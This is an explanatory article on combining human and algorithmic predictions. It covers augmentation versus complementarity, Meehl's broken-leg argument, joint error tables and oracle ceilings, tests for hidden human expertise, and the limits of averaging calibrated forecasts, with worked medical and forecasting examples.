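# Combining human and algorithmic judgements: why training on error patterns and showing predictions to people often fail to improve accuracy

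## What it means to combine human and algorithmic predictions

People and algorithms often predict the same outcome. In this literature, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction, from a points table added up by hand to a large neural network. A judge and a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal record may both estimate how likely the defendant is to offend again before trial. A radiologist and an image classifier may look for the same tear in the same knee scan. In many tasks the two are about equally accurate but go wrong on different cases, so it seems that some combination of them should be more accurate than either. Researchers have tested many combinations. These are often more accurate than the person alone, but much less often more accurate than the better of the two.

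*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses the real experiment behind the knee scan example, in which 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans. Each radiologist gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw a simulated AI's answer, which researchers had prepared instead of using a working model, and then gave a final diagnosis. The 
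first diagnoses were right 76% of the time, the AI's answers 80%, and the final diagnoses 77%.

The radiologists in that example were using assistance, in which a person sees the algorithm's prediction and then decides. Alternatively, a formula can combine the two predictions. It can merge them, for instance by averaging a radiologist's 60% and a classifier's 90% into 75%, or select one case by case, perhaps taking the classifier's answer on sharp scans and the radiologist's on blurred ones. Anyone can inspect a formula and apply it again to the same cases. A person given assistance combines the predictions in their head, so others can't inspect the rule and it may change from one case to the next, but the person can also take account of things that nobody wrote down.

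### How to score a prediction

A person and an algorithm can be compared fairly only if they are doing the same task. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines a prediction task by its possible inputs, its possible answers, and a rule for scoring an answer against the ground truth, the true answer for that case. For a knee diagnosis, the ground truth might come from surgery or a panel of experts. For a defendant, it is usually a record of a new arrest, which is an imperfect stand-in for a new crime because police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. A judge who is thinking partly about whether the defendant will turn up for trial has a different task from an algorithm that predicts new arrests, and will look less accurate for that reason alone.

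Three measures come up again and again:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that are right: 77 correct diagnoses out of 100 give 77%.
- **Calibration** concerns probabilities. If a classifier gives 200 patients a 70% chance of a tear and about 140 of them have one, it is well calibrated at that level.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two patients with tears score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

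A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that police rearrest 30% of released defendants, and that a score assigns every defendant a 30% risk. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no defendant above another. Someone who used it to predict "no new arrest" for every defendant would still be right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% can therefore reflect a lot of skill or none, depending on how common the outcome is.

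### Augmentation and complementarity

Suppose that in 1,000 cases doctors alone make 300 errors, an algorithm alone makes 200, and doctors with the algorithm's help make 230. From the same data, a hospital could report that the algorithm prevented 70 errors, and a critic could report that letting doctors make the final decision added 30 to the algorithm's total.

Augmentation means that the combination is more accurate than the person alone. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, means that it is more accurate than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. The gain in complementarity is the lower of the two separate error rates minus the combined error rate. In the example, this is 20 − 23, or minus three percentage points, so there is augmentation without complementarity.

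Augmentation can be very easy to achieve. A person who copied the algorithm's answer in a random 70% of cases and kept their own answer in the rest would on average be right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% = 77% of the time. So the seven-point improvement in the example is not evidence that the person used any judgement about when to trust the algorithm.

Campagner and colleagues give figures for seven medical experiments. In each, as in the knee study, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then made a final diagnosis.

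| What the clinicians judged | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Possible bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammatory lesions in capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% |
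| Colorectal lesions in video clips | 77% | 73% | 80% |

All seven experiments show augmentation, but only three show complementarity (the fractures, the colitis and the colorectal lesions), and in those three the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI. Seven experiments are too few to settle much, and the largest gain, nine points on spinal fractures, comes from 7 orthopaedists and just 12 images. Still, the number of successes here depends on whether success means augmentation or complementarity.

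Augmentation and complementarity are both useful yardsticks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found augmentation on average but no complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where nothing rules it out, they add, most people assume that a combined system should be better than the human or the algorithm alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

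### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of what a person can add to a formula is older than AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the informal judgement of clinicians with statistical rules, which predict an outcome from how often it occurred in similar past cases. He considered only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and he required that the clinician and the rule have the same data.

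*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess assembled 21 facts about each prisoner who came before the Illinois parole board, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added them up, a sum anyone could do on paper. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared the score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. It roughly matched whichever psychiatrist was better at each kind of prediction, and clearly beat the weaker one on violations. Predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the score. Predictions that he was likely to violate it were right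 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the score. The score also gave a prediction for everyone, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later evidence also favoured statistical methods. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction, meaning any formal or statistical method, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. It substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Recht's breakdown of the same data, the mechanical method led by five percentage points or more in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and others, statistical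 methods did better in 52%, the two performed similarly in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

Recht argues that under Meehl's conditions this result is true almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them have a tear. Someone who has only the records will be right most often by predicting "tear" for all 100, which is correct 70 times. A clinician who instead labels 30 of the patients healthy can only guess which 30, because the records are identical. On average, 49 of the 70 "tear" predictions and 9 of the 30 "healthy" predictions will be correct, for a total of 58. The best prediction depends only on how often patients with that record have tears, which a statistical rule estimates by counting. Recht's reservation is that the comparison favours the rule from the start, because it measures average performance and uses only machine-readable data.

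Meehl himself described a case where the argument might fail. In his example, a statistical table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table will still give 90% because it doesn't account for injuries. A "broken leg" is now the usual name for a rare, decisive fact that a person knows but that isn't in the algorithm's data. Clinicians can also be right and a rule wrong because the rule is poor. Recht lists missing data and badly chosen inputs among the common faults, and notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they stop being useful within years.

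Meehl did not think that this rescued clinical judgement as a whole. If a clinician says that a case is different, he replied, we should count how often the clinician has been right when saying so. Each override gains a right answer if the algorithm was wrong and loses one if it was right, so a doctor who spots 20 genuine broken legs in a year and imagines 30 more ends up with ten fewer correct predictions than the algorithm alone. Meehl therefore concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word," the line from which Recht takes his title.

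These findings allow two expectations of combining people with algorithms. People may add little, since a formula with the same data is usually as good or better and overriding it more often does harm than good. Or they may correct some of the algorithm's errors, even if they are less accurate on average. The studies that Grove and colleagues pooled compared the average accuracy of people and formulas, which does not show who was right on which case. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the algorithm 80%, the algorithm errs on 200 cases in 1,000. The person could be wrong on all of those 200 or right on all of them, and the two averages would be the same. Campagner and colleagues express this formally as two conditions that can both hold. Meehl's thesis is the condition that the algorithm outperforms the person both on cases where the disease is present and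 on cases where it is absent. The broken-leg idea is the condition that the person sometimes catches a disease the algorithm misses and sometimes rejects one of its false alarms.

### The dispute over the yardstick

Researchers disagree about whether complementarity should be the goal of combining human and algorithmic predictions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that it should be "an explicit engineering goal", measured by gains over the better of the two sources alone. The copying example above supports this stricter standard, because a team that has to beat only the unaided person can claim success even if the person contributes nothing beyond following the algorithm some of the time. It also requires a comparison with the algorithm alone, which an institution that is proud of keeping people involved may prefer not to make.

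Ferrario and colleagues think that complementarity is a poor gold standard on its own, for four reasons. No settled theory explains when it should occur. It can be seen only once the true answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whose prediction to trust for a current patient. It is purely relative, so a person with 51% accuracy and an algorithm with 52% achieve it if they reach 54% together, even though their predictions are still too inaccurate to rely on. And as a yes-or-no label, it leaves out how large the gain was and what it took to achieve.

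Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voices in robbery calls with those in police interviews. The examiner is accurate, the speaker-recognition tool is accurate within its tested conditions, and they usually agree. More rounds of checking between them would raise accuracy slightly, but each round takes up the examiner's time, needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, and delays hearings. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting this extra work and delay from the gain in accuracy, at an exchange rate that each institution sets for itself. If a combination gains three percentage points over the better single source and takes two extra minutes per case, a clinic that requires at least one point per minute has a net gain of one point, while a clinic that requires two points per minute has a net loss of one point.

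They would still count complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as validation, training and monitoring after deployment. They argue that it is not sufficient for reliability, and not necessary either, since deferring to an algorithm that makes no errors is perfectly reliable even though nothing can beat it. They advise regulators not to mandate complementarity.

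The four objections are not equally strong. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy, too, is known only afterwards, so that objection applies to nearly every measure in the field. The objections about low absolute accuracy, size and cost are sound when a study reports only success or failure, but lose most of their force once it reports all three accuracies and the time spent. The hardest objection to answer is that decisions serve purposes other than accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues mention fairness, legal compliance and institutional accountability. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several roles for the person in an automated decision. Some are corrective, such as catching errors and adjusting to the particular situation, which resembles Meehl's broken-leg example. The others have little to do with the error rate. They include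 keeping the system going when something fails, justifying the decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, and giving them somebody to hold accountable. However accurate the risk score is, a parent who may lose custody of a child has a claim to be heard by someone who can listen and reply. Recht makes the related point that judges and doctors often weigh benefits to the individual that averages do not capture.

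If reasons like these rule out using the algorithm alone, then the person alone is the realistic alternative, and augmentation is the right test of whether to introduce the tool. The comparison with the algorithm still matters because it shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the decision to a person. In the example of 70%, 80% and 77%, a person using the algorithm makes 30 more errors in every 1,000 cases than the algorithm alone. An institution may reasonably accept those errors in return for a hearing and an accountable decision-maker, provided that it gets them. A person who simply approves the algorithm's output provides neither, which is one reason Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine rather than just require that a person be somewhere in it.

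## Measuring whether there is anything to gain

Before combining a person's predictions with an algorithm's, it is worth checking whether the combination could be more accurate than either alone. The check needs both sets of predictions for the same cases, and the true outcomes. The person has to predict before seeing the algorithm's output, because people who have seen it tend to repeat its mistakes.

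The planner also has to decide whether to measure human accuracy by individual or group answers, since groups usually beat individuals. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online were right 43.5% of the time individually and 49.9% of the time by majority vote. Comparing groups of different sizes can therefore mislead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* at first had about seven unassisted answers per question on one task but only about three assisted ones. This made unassisted people look more accurate than assisted people until the researchers removed the extra answers.

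### The joint error table

Suppose that a doctor and a classifier each judge the same 1,000 patients. The doctor is right about 700 of them and the classifier about 800. Sorting the patients by who was right gives the joint error table:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Doctor wrong | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

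The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the algorithm is wrong, here 10%. The risk is the share in which the person is wrong and the algorithm is right, here 20%. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where people and a language model checked AI outputs, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. An oracle is an imaginary chooser that picks the right answer whenever the person or the algorithm has it, and its accuracy is the oracle ceiling. In the example, it fails only on the 100 patients that both got wrong, so the ceiling is 90%.

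The oracle is right about 600 + 100 + 200 patients. Subtracting the classifier's 600 + 200 leaves the opportunity, 100. If the doctor had been the better source, subtracting the doctor's 600 + 100 would have left the risk. The oracle's gain over the better single source therefore always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. This means a large opportunity is not enough. If the opportunity is 20% and the risk is 1%, the person is 19 percentage points more accurate than the algorithm, and keeping the algorithm could add at most one point to the person's accuracy.

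The table depends on the two accuracies and on how often the doctor and the classifier err on the same patients. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 30% × 20% = 6% of the patients, but in the table both are wrong on 10%. This four-point difference is the excess joint error, a measure of error correlation. It lowers both the opportunity and the risk by four points, from 14% and 24% with independent errors to 10% and 20%.

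Knowing that both sources are well calibrated also doesn't show whether combining them can improve accuracy. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 90% chance of a tear, and 90 of them have one. A classifier calls ten of the 100 healthy. Those ten could be exactly the ten healthy patients, or they could all have tears, and the doctor would be perfectly calibrated either way. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns several sources' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations be less accurate than the worst source, unless it follows the same source essentially every time. The only exception is that a rule can safely defer to a calibrated source that is completely certain. Otherwise, a guarantee requires further assumptions or data, such as independent predictions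 or past data on how the predictions and outcomes occur together. The joint error table is the simplest form of such data.

The table also shows how accurate a rule for choosing between the two answers must be to beat the classifier. The choice matters only for the 300 patients about whom exactly one source is right. Always following the classifier gets exactly one third of them wrong, so the rule's error rate on those patients must be below one third. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) derives the same break-even point for choosing among AI systems: the oracle's gain divided by the share of cases where the choice matters, which here is 10% ÷ 30%. A rule that chose wrongly for 80 of the 300 would get 20 more patients right than the classifier, and one that chose wrongly for 120 would get 20 fewer right.

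The ceiling applies only to rules that choose one of the two answers or average them. A model that pools evidence can sometimes be right where both sources were wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a blood test and a physical examination each put one patient's risk at 40%. Each result alone would lead to the prediction "no disease", but each has raised the odds of disease sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9. If the two err independently, together they raise the odds to 36:9, an 80% chance of disease.

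### Why the oracle ceiling misleads

If two people independently guess the results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, then on average both are right 250 times, only the first is right 250 times, only the second is right 250 times, and both are wrong 250 times. The oracle ceiling is therefore 75%, which is 25 points above either guesser. But no rule that uses only the guesses can be expected to be right more than half the time, because the guesses are unrelated to how the coin lands. The oracle reaches 75% only because it already knows whether each answer is correct, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) says of choosing among language models.

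Adding guessers makes this worse. The ceiling is 87.5% with three guessers and 99.9% with ten. *OrchSLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern with small language models answering science questions. The ceiling kept rising with more models, but the accuracy of the rule for choosing among their answers typically peaked at three or four. More disagreement meant the rule could correct more errors, but it could also replace more right answers with wrong ones.

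Noise raises the ceiling for skilled predictors too. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, the statistical rule was right for 70 of them, while the clinician could only guess which 30 to call healthy. On average, 9 of those 30 guesses are right by luck where the rule is wrong, which raises the ceiling to 79%.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of senior experts on 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The models were right 63% of the time and the experts 42%, and always picking whichever was right would raise accuracy to a ceiling of 78%. The researchers see substantial complementary signal in this, though they caution that the ceiling does not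 supply a usable rule for choosing between the two. But if the experts' successes had been unrelated to the models', the expected counts would have been about 23, 33, 14 and 19, almost the same as the real ones. The table shows that the models and experts do not share many errors, but not whether the experts' 13 successes came from knowledge or luck. With so few cases, even the share of pitches that only the experts got right, 15%, is uncertain by about seven points either way.

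In practice, choosing rules tend to fall far short of their ceilings. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods for choosing among language models on five benchmarks, and many levelled off at a similar accuracy, well below the oracle. More training data, larger models for reading the question and further training added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The researchers suspect that the methods need better inputs, such as a model's first attempt at the answer, because the question alone may not be enough to predict which model will do badly on it. For people and AI, Xu and colleagues report an opportunity of 8.9%, but their basic choosing rule gained only 0.4 points.

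### Testing whether people know something extra

One way to separate knowledge from noise is to look at cases that are identical in the algorithm's data. Any algorithm with only that data must treat them alike. If a person can still tell which patients will turn out to be ill, the person must be using something else. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

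1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the person's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the person really made. A person with no extra knowledge should do about as well as the shuffled predictions. If the real predictions have fewer errors than almost every shuffled set, luck is an unlikely explanation.

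Suppose two patients have the same record, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment, both decisions were correct, and swapping them would make both wrong. If the doctor had made the same decision for both patients, or if both or neither had needed treatment, swapping would not change the number of errors.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which assigns points based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. Doctors admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% needed it, and were right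 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and admitting everyone with a score above 7, 79% of the time. But the doctors were being cautious, and they admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, compared with 73% for the cut-off at 7.

The test nevertheless found that the doctors knew something that was not in the inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the doctors had no extra knowledge, the two numbers should be about equal. (With 100 pairs, the numbers were 5 and 1, which luck would produce about 6% of the time.) The result does not depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because each harmful swap creates one error of each kind.

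A less accurate source can therefore still add useful information. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two factors. An algorithm has a precise measurement of the first but no data on the second. An expert observes both, but can tell only whether each is high or low. The expert may be less accurate overall and still have information that no algorithm limited to the first factor could supply.

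The emergency-department result applies only to the nine inputs to the score, so an algorithm with more data might capture what the doctors knew. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out and the patient's electronic record may not list them. The test also measures how sure we can be that some knowledge exists, not how much there is. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, swapping made no difference. And a decision can affect the outcome it is supposed to predict, since only a patient who has gone home can be readmitted. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small here, because a different specialist usually decides on urgent treatment and the data include readmissions. The problem is harder to dismiss in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers. An adviser's action might be linked to a student's results because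 the adviser chose the right student, or because the action helped.

### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

Identical pairs are easy to find when each case has only nine coarse inputs, but no two X-rays are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use groups of algorithmically indistinguishable cases, within which no model from a chosen class can predict the outcome to any useful degree. Formally, the covariance between each model's predictions and the outcomes within the group must have an absolute value of at most α, a small number. Any link between a person's predictions and the outcomes within such a group is something the models have missed.

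One way to use that link is to fit a straight line within each group that predicts the outcome from the person's prediction. The researchers prove that in each group the line has a lower squared error than every model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between the person's predictions and the outcomes, minus 2α. Squared error is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

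They tried the grouping on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But on 148 of the X-rays all eight algorithms answered "yes", so none of them could separate the sick patients from the healthy ones. The radiologists could partly tell these patients apart, and one of them cleared 43% of the healthy ones while recognising 84% of the sick ones.

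This is evidence of knowledge, but using that knowledge would hardly have improved accuracy. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so each algorithm, which predicted the condition for all of them, was right about 106. Giving the whole group to that radiologist would have corrected 18 false alarms and introduced 17 missed cases, a net gain of one patient. The second radiologist would have corrected 20 and missed 29, and the third would have corrected 8 and missed 7. The radiologists look clearly better in the study because it measures accuracy by correlation, which is scored as zero when every patient gets the same answer.

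The radiologists also had no information beyond the X-rays, so a better model might learn to detect what they saw. Because the "true" diagnoses were the majority vote of five other radiologists, part of the radiologists' agreement with them may reflect shared habits of reading X-rays.

A related paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), returned to the bleeding patients. Grouping 2,893 of them by identical inputs produced 669 groups, most with just a handful of patients. Grouping together patients whom a class of small decision trees could not tell apart produced only seven. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these seven groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on the 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could be due to chance. One policy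 consulted the doctors about a single group and automated the remaining 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need admission, it cut the share admitted from 77% to 54%. However, it caught 97.4% of those who did need admission, below the minimum of 99% that clinical guidelines expect.

### What the extra knowledge is worth

A clinician may know something that the records don't show, but not enough to change the best decision. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, suppose that 12 of the 30 patients the clinician calls healthy really are healthy, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. The clinician is then doing better than chance, but 18 of the 30 still have a tear, so "tear" remains the best answer for all 100 patients and accuracy stays at 70%.

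The relative harm of the two errors can change this. Suppose that a missed tear counts as one unit of harm and an unnecessary operation as two. Operating on all 100 patients leads to 30 unnecessary operations, or 60 units of harm. Sparing the 30 patients whom the clinician calls healthy leads to 18 missed tears and 18 unnecessary operations, or 18 + 36 = 54 units. Using the clinician's labels now reduces harm by six units per 100 patients.

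Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a general method for this calculation in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They define the value of information as how much it could improve the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how it relates to the outcomes. What a person adds to an algorithm is the ideal payoff with both sets of predictions minus the ideal payoff with the algorithm's alone. To estimate this, they train one model to predict outcomes from the algorithm's predictions and another to predict them from both sources. They then take the best decision according to each model and compare the average payoffs on cases held out from training, so that noise isn't counted as information. The person's contribution can also be free text. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used radiologists' written reports and checked them against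 blood tests, to avoid judging radiologists by other radiologists. The reports added information to all five AI models tested, and each model added information to the reports.

Their analysis of an earlier deepfake experiment shows how much information people can leave unused. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value available, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%.

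The same method can rank algorithms that look equally good. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI's usefulness to a person depends on the joint value of the AI's and the person's information, which a benchmark score for the AI alone does not measure. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Two algorithms were each off by about 14% on average, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. By the researchers' measure, that algorithm had about twice as much to add to the participants' own estimates. It reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other reduced them by 6.0, with overlapping margins of uncertainty. When participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where the algorithm had information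 they lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The measure picked the more useful algorithm, but it estimates what an ideal user could gain, and real users may gain much less.

### Choosing the next step

If the opportunity or the risk is close to zero, or the possible gain is smaller than the cost of a second opinion, it makes sense to use the better source alone.

There may be a sizeable opportunity to improve on the algorithm but no sign that the person's predictions are linked to the outcomes once the algorithm's inputs are taken into account. A model trained on those predictions would then be learning from noise. Before giving up, the planner should check that there were enough matched cases to detect a link and that the person had information the algorithm lacked. A doctor who reads only the record, for example, doesn't know what an examination would reveal. If the person lacked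 such private information, the next step is to collect it by letting people examine or question the patient and write down what they find. Some of these findings, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, can become new inputs to the algorithm.

Collecting more information from people also makes sense when they clearly know something but their answers are of little use. A yes-or-no decision can leave out much of what a person knows. The emergency doctors' admission decisions, for example, combined an estimate of risk with a wish to be safe, so a stated probability or a written reason might have been more informative. If the person and the algorithm had the same inputs, as with the chest X-rays, improving the algorithm may be easier than keeping a person involved in every case.

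If the person's information is worth more than it costs, the next step is to combine it with the algorithm's prediction. The builder can train the combination on the cases already collected, keeping some aside to check that the gain is real.

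## Averaging, voting and other fixed rules

The simplest way to combine predictions is with a fixed rule, which needs no past cases because it does not depend on how the sources' errors have coincided before. If a radiologist puts the chance of a tear at 40% and a classifier puts it at 90%, averaging gives 65%. Following the more confident source gives 90%, because 90% is further from 50%. A majority vote needs a third opinion, since two sources that disagree produce a tie. These rules suit an institution that has just bought an algorithm and has no record yet of how the algorithm's errors compare with those of the staff.

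### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose that a manager and a statistical model both forecast a shop's weekly sales, and that neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, where s₁ is the smaller, and an error correlation of r. Each source's average squared error is then its error variance, s₁² or s₂². The error variance of the equal average is

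(s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁s₂) ÷ 4.

Equal weights are rarely the best ones. If the worse source gets a weight of w and the better source gets the rest, the variance is lowest when

w = (s₁² − r·s₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂),

and at that weight it equals s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the manager's have a standard deviation of 1.25, the error variance is 1.00 for the model alone and 1.56 for the manager alone.

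| Error correlation | Variance of the equal average | Best weight for the manager | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 39% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 29% | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | −40% | 0.95 |

The equal average is more accurate than the model at a correlation of 0.5 and less accurate at 0.8. The two are equally accurate at about 0.58, where the manager's best weight is 25%. In general, an equal average beats the better source only if the worse source's best weight is more than 25%.

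The manager's best weight falls to zero when the error correlation reaches s₁ ÷ s₂, which here is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. At that correlation, whenever the model is one unit too high, the manager is on average 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 unit too high as well, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't help predict the direction of the model's error. Above 0.8 the best weight is negative. The manager now tends to err in the same direction as the model but by more, so a manager's forecast above the model's suggests that the model's is too high, and the best correction moves away from the manager's forecast. People would be unwilling to use a negative weight without plenty of data on past errors.

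A weaker second source with uncorrelated errors can therefore add more than a stronger but redundant one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about forecasting with language models. In the sales example, averaging the model with the manager reduces the variance to 0.64 if their errors are uncorrelated. Averaging it with an equally accurate second model reduces the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9.

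For yes-or-no events, forecasters usually call squared error the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) restates the classical result that the error of an average splits into one term for the members' accuracy and another for their diversity. With two sources, the squared error of the equal average is the mean of their two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. If the patient in the opening example does have a tear, the radiologist's squared error is 0.36 and the classifier's is 0.01, which average 0.185. The gap between their forecasts is 0.5, and a quarter of its square is 0.0625. Subtracting gives 0.1225, the squared error of their average forecast of 65%.

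The split gives a quick check on real data. An equal average beats the better source if the mean squared gap between the forecasts is more than twice the difference between their Brier scores. If the gap is smaller than the difference, no positive weight on the worse source will help, which is another form of the correlation threshold. The split also implies that the average never has a larger squared error than the worse source.

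### Why no fixed rule is safe for yes-or-no answers

That last guarantee no longer holds when the combination must answer yes or no and is scored by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues proved that a fixed rule that really combines the sources can then do worse than every one of them. For example, suppose there are two hospitals with 15 patients each. Sources A and B give the same probabilities in both hospitals, but the outcomes differ.

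| Patients | A's probability | B's probability | Positive in hospital 1 | Positive in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

Both sources are perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. In hospital 1, for example, A gives ten patients a probability of 0.9, and nine of them are positive. It gives the other five 0.4, and two of them are positive. If each source answers yes above 0.5 and no below, each classifies 12 patients correctly in either hospital.

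In hospital 1, following the more confident source means wrongly answering yes for both patients on whom A and B disagree, so the rule gets 11 right, fewer than either source alone. Averaging has the same result, because the average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65, which also means yes. A rule fitted to the joint data from hospital 1 would answer yes only when both sources give 0.9, and would get 13 right. In hospital 2, following the more confident source gets 13 right, and the rule fitted in hospital 1 gets 11.

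A rule that uses only the two probabilities must treat the hospitals alike. Answering yes to both disagreements fails in hospital 1, and answering no to both fails in hospital 2. The only other options are to follow A both times or B both times, which gives 12 in either hospital. Peng and colleagues' proof generalises this. For each source, they construct a situation in which the rule's departure from that source is a mistake and no other source does worse than the rule. They then merge these situations into one in which the rule is less accurate than every source.

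Whether averaging improves accuracy can also depend on the score used. In hospital 1, A and B each have a Brier score of 0.140. Their average has a better score, 0.132, but gets one fewer patient right. Averaging makes the probabilities less extreme for the two patients on whom A and B disagree, which reduces the squared error, but both probabilities are still on the wrong side of 50%.

The theorem's exception applies only to a source that is completely certain. When a source gives a probability of 0.95, the 5% of cases where it is wrong may all be ones where the other source disagrees. Peng and colleagues use the exception to suggest that one party should make the decisions and the other should override only obvious mistakes. This is very close to Meehl's broken leg case and has the same weakness. The guarantee holds only if people are always right when they feel certain, but doctors can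 also feel certain about exceptions that aren't real.

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee that averaging will work, but not that averaging usually fails.

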